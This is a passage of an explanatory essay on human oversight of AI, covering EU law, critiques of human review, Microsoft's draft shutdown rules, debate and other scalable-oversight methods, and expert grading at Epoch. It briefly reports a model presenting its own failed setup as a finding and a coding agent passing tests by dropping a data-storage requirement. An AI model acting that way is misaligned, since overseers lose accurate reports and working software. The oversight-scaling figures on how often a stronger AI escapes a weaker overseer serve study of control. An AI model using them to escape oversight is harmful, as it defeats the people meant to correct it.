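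Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, two qualified people must each confirm it separately, though some police and border uses are exempt.

These requirements do not apply yet. High-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

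Even then, Article 14 will apply to only some AI triage, and it will matter most for medical scans. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts the detection of financial fraud, and software used only for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, people can request human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay a loan. They can get an explanation, give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive gives this power to the applicant, whereas Article 14 gives power to someone who oversees the system. The applicant may also know something the lender doesn't, such as that a missed payment was the bank's mistake.

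Checking that a reviewer exists is much easier than checking that the review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive. A hospital could pass a checklist by installing a stop button and warning staff about over-reliance on AI. But such warnings did not stop over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. A stop button can also fail. If an AI is disconnecting infected machines one by one, stopping it halfway could leave the pharmacy cut off from the wards while the attack continues elsewhere.

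### When a reviewer takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He says the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies require of them, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Because the policies are written as if people can, he argues, a government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and avoid responsibility for the harm.

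At a hypothetical bank, an analyst has two minutes to review each account that an AI proposes to freeze. The AI is nearly always right, and the analyst sees only the data it used. When the bank freezes a small company's account by mistake and the company can't pay its staff, the records show that the analyst approved the decision, but they don't name the managers who chose the software, the threshold and the two-minute limit. Green described similar pressure in comments to the Financial Times about bans on Gmail accounts, saying that the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

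*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) questions the same assumption in US policy, where keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

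Some human reviewers do improve decisions, as the senior readers in Aberdeen did. This is a good reason not to abolish review everywhere, but Green's proposal would allow review in such cases, because the program could show evidence that review works.

Another reply is that review serves purposes other than accuracy. A customer may want to explain the situation to someone who can change the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the AI. But the analyst with two minutes per account doesn't provide this either, because the customer never gets to speak to them. This kind of review needs someone with time to listen and the power to unfreeze the account.

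Green's alternative also has weaknesses. Public approval takes time, and a plan approved in January may not cover an attack in June, so somebody still needs the authority to respond immediately. Green also writes about government agencies, whereas private banks and many hospitals don't normally submit their software for public review. These organizations could still apply his main test by measuring whether their reviewers improve decisions and by holding the managers who set the workload responsible for the results. Paying reviewers for correct final answers would not be enough, because checking rarely increases their pay when the AI is rarely wrong.

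### Microsoft's draft rules for its own models

AI companies also take positions on human authority. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the MAI models it develops itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

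Under Microsoft's draft code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown by authorized people, and any AI agents it delegates work to must also obey shutdown instructions (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). When a model works on its own, it must stop at an agreed point unless it gets new permission to continue. It must also fail at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code. A model that refuses to finish a job may therefore be working as Microsoft intended, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*.

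These rules apply whether or not the person is a better judge than the model. If a hospital administrator orders a model to stop isolating infected servers, the model must stop, even if its assessment of the attack is right. Microsoft accepts that drawback to keep control, but the draft can't ensure that the administrator's decision is a good one.

The draft is also only a statement of intent. Microsoft was not using it to train models when it was published. The company planned to revise it after a six-week consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027. Hennis notes that the draft doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts or change anyone's legal duties.

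The code also settles only some questions about whose wishes count. The code comes first, then the policies of the operator (the organization that deploys the model), then the user's preferences. If a bank's analyst uses an MAI model to review accounts, the bank is the operator and the analyst is the user. A customer whose account they freeze is neither, and has a say only if the bank's policy or the law provides one.

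## What scalable oversight methods still ask of people

The right to stop a model is of little use to someone who can't tell when the model is wrong. Recognizing errors gets harder as AI systems take on work that their supervisors could not do themselves. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. These methods use AI for most of the checking and leave a narrower judgment to a person.

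| Method | What AI does | What the person judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers | Which answer the arguments support |
| Critique | One AI lists problems in another's work | Which objections are valid and serious |
| Task division | Splits a question and combines the answers | The parts that the AI can't settle |
| Sample audit | Gives a verdict on every case | Whether the verdicts in a random sample are right |
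| Machine-checked proof | Writes a proof that software can check | Whether the proven statement is the one that matters |

### Choosing between two arguments

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs receive opposite answers to a question. In each round, both defend their own answer and attack the other. A judge who knows less than either AI then reads the arguments and picks an answer. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

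Early experiments with debate had mixed results, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judges answer directly. Lacking a text is a different disadvantage from the one facing the overseer of a very capable AI, who would lack knowledge or ability.

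Carro and colleagues therefore ran an experiment without a hidden text. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were people recruited through Prolific. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each person chose an answer, read one debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

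The numbers of people below follow from the published percentages.

| What participants did between answers | People | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questioned one AI adviser | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Read a debate, with a group discussion to follow | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Read a debate, with a discussion with two AIs to follow | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 |

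The main result is a statistically significant rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But with two options per question, guessing would be right half the time, so this group started unusually low. If that was partly bad luck, some of the rise would have happened anyway. The final 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, since the group had only 92 people. The combined result for the three debate groups is more convincing, with accuracy rising from 48% to 59% among 324 people.

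Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was also too close to 50% to show that they had learned something general.

Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in those groups. Counting votes seemed to work better. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes and gave confident people more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

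People's confidence after a debate also indicated how likely they were to be right. In two of the debate groups, people were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100. An organization could accept confident judgments and send the rest to an expert.

The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before reading a debate and 96.0% after, and GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant.

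Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising with human judges than with weaker AI ones. Gemma's result supports this, but Gemini had only seven points left to gain. Gemini was also far more accurate than the people, even before it read anything, so it was the better choice for anyone who only wanted correct answers to these questions.

AI judges also did better than people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. So debate may help people judge questions they know little about, but neither study suggests that people are the best judges.

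In both studies, the researchers knew the answers and made sure one debater defended the right one. In real use, both answers might be wrong. A judge who can only pick a winner can't correct that, so someone also has to decide whether the debate is about the right question.

### Objections, smaller questions and samples

An AI critic lists what is wrong with an answer or a program that another AI wrote. A person then decides which objections are valid and whether the work needs to change. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They helped by throwing out bad objections, much as the arbitrators in London did with false alarms.

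A person can reject a critic's bad objection only if they understand the work well enough to see why it's bad. Otherwise they may follow the critic, as fact-checkers followed the AI's verdicts, or search less carefully when the critic finds nothing, as some mammogram readers may have done.

Some researchers also give this judgment to an AI. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak AI judge receives a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes the reward for training a stronger model. People would then have to decide whether the judge is good enough to train other models, rather than judge each answer themselves.

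In task division, an AI splits a large question into smaller ones, people or AIs answer those, and an AI combines the answers. For example, checking whether a contract is fair might become 10 questions, one for each clause. If each answer has a 98% chance of being right, errors are independent, and a single error makes the conclusion wrong, the conclusion has only an 82% chance of being right.

The way a task is split into smaller questions can also be wrong. Two clauses that are harmless separately may be unfair together, and someone who sees one clause at a time can't notice this. In the crowd experiments, raters received questions about gardening when the real question was whether an assistant was manipulating someone. A person therefore still needs to look at the whole task and judge whether answering the smaller questions would settle it.

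If someone audits a random sample of 300 verdicts and finds no errors, the AI's error rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of cases, so 300 checks are enough for this estimate whether the AI has issued ten thousand verdicts or ten million.

But this works only if the auditor recognizes errors. An auditor who overlooks half of them could report no errors when the true rate is nearly 2%. Auditing needs few people, but they have to be experts who can judge each case without relying on the AI, and such experts become harder to find as the AI's work gets more difficult.

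### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model how oversight changes when the AI becomes much more capable than its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between the two and use Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players. If the AI's rating in the game is *g* points higher than the overseer's, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

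The overseer wins half of the games if the ratings are equal, 24% if the AI is 200 points ahead, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800.

Engels and colleagues model a player's rating in an oversight game as a function of its general ability. The rating stays flat while the player is too weak to do the task at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. A large gap in general ability may therefore matter a lot in one game and very little in another. The researchers first checked the model on a version of Nim, a simple game in which players take objects from piles, and then fitted it to four oversight games between AI systems.

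They also used it to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The figures below are the estimated chances of success when the gap in general ability is 400 Elo points.

| Game | Chance of success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers | 13.5 |
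| Backdoor Code, about flaws hidden in software | 10.0 |
| Wargames | 9.4 |

These chances fall further when the AI under oversight is stronger. Even debate, by far the best of the four, fails almost half the time.

Splitting a gap into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds chances to fail. Suppose the gap in game ratings is 400 points and every step has to succeed. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed 6% of the time. Splitting can help if overseeing is easier than evading oversight. If the overseer effectively starts each step with a 300-point advantage, one step succeeds 36% of the time, two steps 41% and four steps 33%.

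In a nested system, people would do the first step and AI models the later ones. The person might need to judge only an AI slightly more capable than themselves, but if they trusted the wrong model, every later step would depend on it. The four games can't show how well a person would do, because all the players were AI models. The games also had clear winners, whereas an overseer at work may never find out that they failed.

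### Checking the statement instead of the proof

In formal verification, the overseer's chances of catching a faulty proof don't depend on how capable the AI is. Somebody first writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. An AI then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a small piece of software called a proof checker examines every step. If a step doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

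Until recently, writing such proofs took experts years, so it was practical for few projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The specifications were formal statements converted automatically from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but the proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes.

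OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes proofs about 180 million lines long, which would take a person almost six years to read at one line a second without stopping. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. A human reviewer therefore has nothing useful to add by reading the proofs, but still has to decide whether they prove the right statements.

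The statements are fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to 239 specific entry points and to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Someone who uses one of these libraries on a phone with another kind of processor has to judge whether the guarantee carries over.

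People also have to judge whether not crashing is enough. A compression library that returned an empty file every time would never crash, but it would destroy its users' data. A stronger specification would require that compressing and then decompressing a file return the original. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project that has proved this property for a widely used compression format. But a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too, so the specification also has to constrain the format or size of the compressed output.

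Lorica also gives a practical example of such a gap. A coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed all the tests because none of them checked that data was stored, which the developers presumably took for granted.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the computer and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this. But their argument is consistent with the limits of the Anthropic project, where the proofs show only what the fuzz tests were designed to detect.

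Two recent results in mathematics show that some statements are much harder to check than others. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The first proof, from 1995, was 129 pages long and took months to verify. When Anthropic published a computer-checked version in 2026, software confirmed that its statement of the theorem matched the one in a standard library of formal mathematics. Anyone who can read the formal language can compare that statement with the familiar one.

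The other result is OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Software can check the steps, but physicists have to judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

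AI will probably take over part of this work as well. A model could read a specification and show the user that an empty file would satisfy it, or ask whether the database needs to keep its data after a restart. The user would then only need to say which behavior they want. A better model would still need that answer because it is a preference, though the model may learn to predict it. Nobody appears to have measured how often people notice that a specification is incomplete, or whether they do so more often than current models.

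### Experts grading AI research work

No checker can prove that a chart is clear or that an experiment is worth running. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, therefore had its experts grade AI work by the standard they apply to their own staff. In the first round, six models tried 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got roughly the same information as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt without human help.

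*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

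The experts were better at avoiding things that are mistakes by anyone's standard, such as reporting a faulty setup as a discovery. They were also better at matching Epoch's taste, which partly determines whether a chart is too crowded. Another organization might prefer the extra detail. Neither advantage depended much on private information. Epoch's staff knew things about their work that a new employee wouldn't, but the models had examples of the house style and still didn't follow it well.

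In November 2026, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had nearly the same score on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An organization that chose between them by benchmark scores would have missed the 17-point difference, which people found by reading the work.

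On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standard. An organization relying on these models for quality control might therefore keep the worse version without knowing a better one existed. This fits the earlier finding that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own.

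Epoch's results are good evidence that expert judgment still improves research work in late 2026, but they come from a few tasks at one organization whose staff also set the standard. The models also had only one attempt, which is a harder test than normal work, where an employee would send a draft back with comments. The models might have met more of the requirements after one round of comments, but a person would still have had to write them.

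The experts' lead may not last long. The best average rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, though the two scores are comparable only if the tasks and grading stayed the same. The first round left out a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks that AI has mastered makes the scores understate its progress. But Hong and colleagues warn that models may have met the easier requirements first, so the last 18 points could take longer than the previous 17.

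The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, also shows rapid progress from a low starting point. People compare AI work on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with what a paid professional delivered. When the index was released, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the figure had risen to 15.8% by July 2026.

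People may remain useful as graders after AI does the work better than they can, since a client doesn't need to be an architect to see that a building plan has no stairs. But graders who judge AI work by comparing it with a professional's will have trouble once most AI work is better than the professional's. They could still say which of two plans they prefer, but they might not notice a structural flaw that the professional would also have missed.
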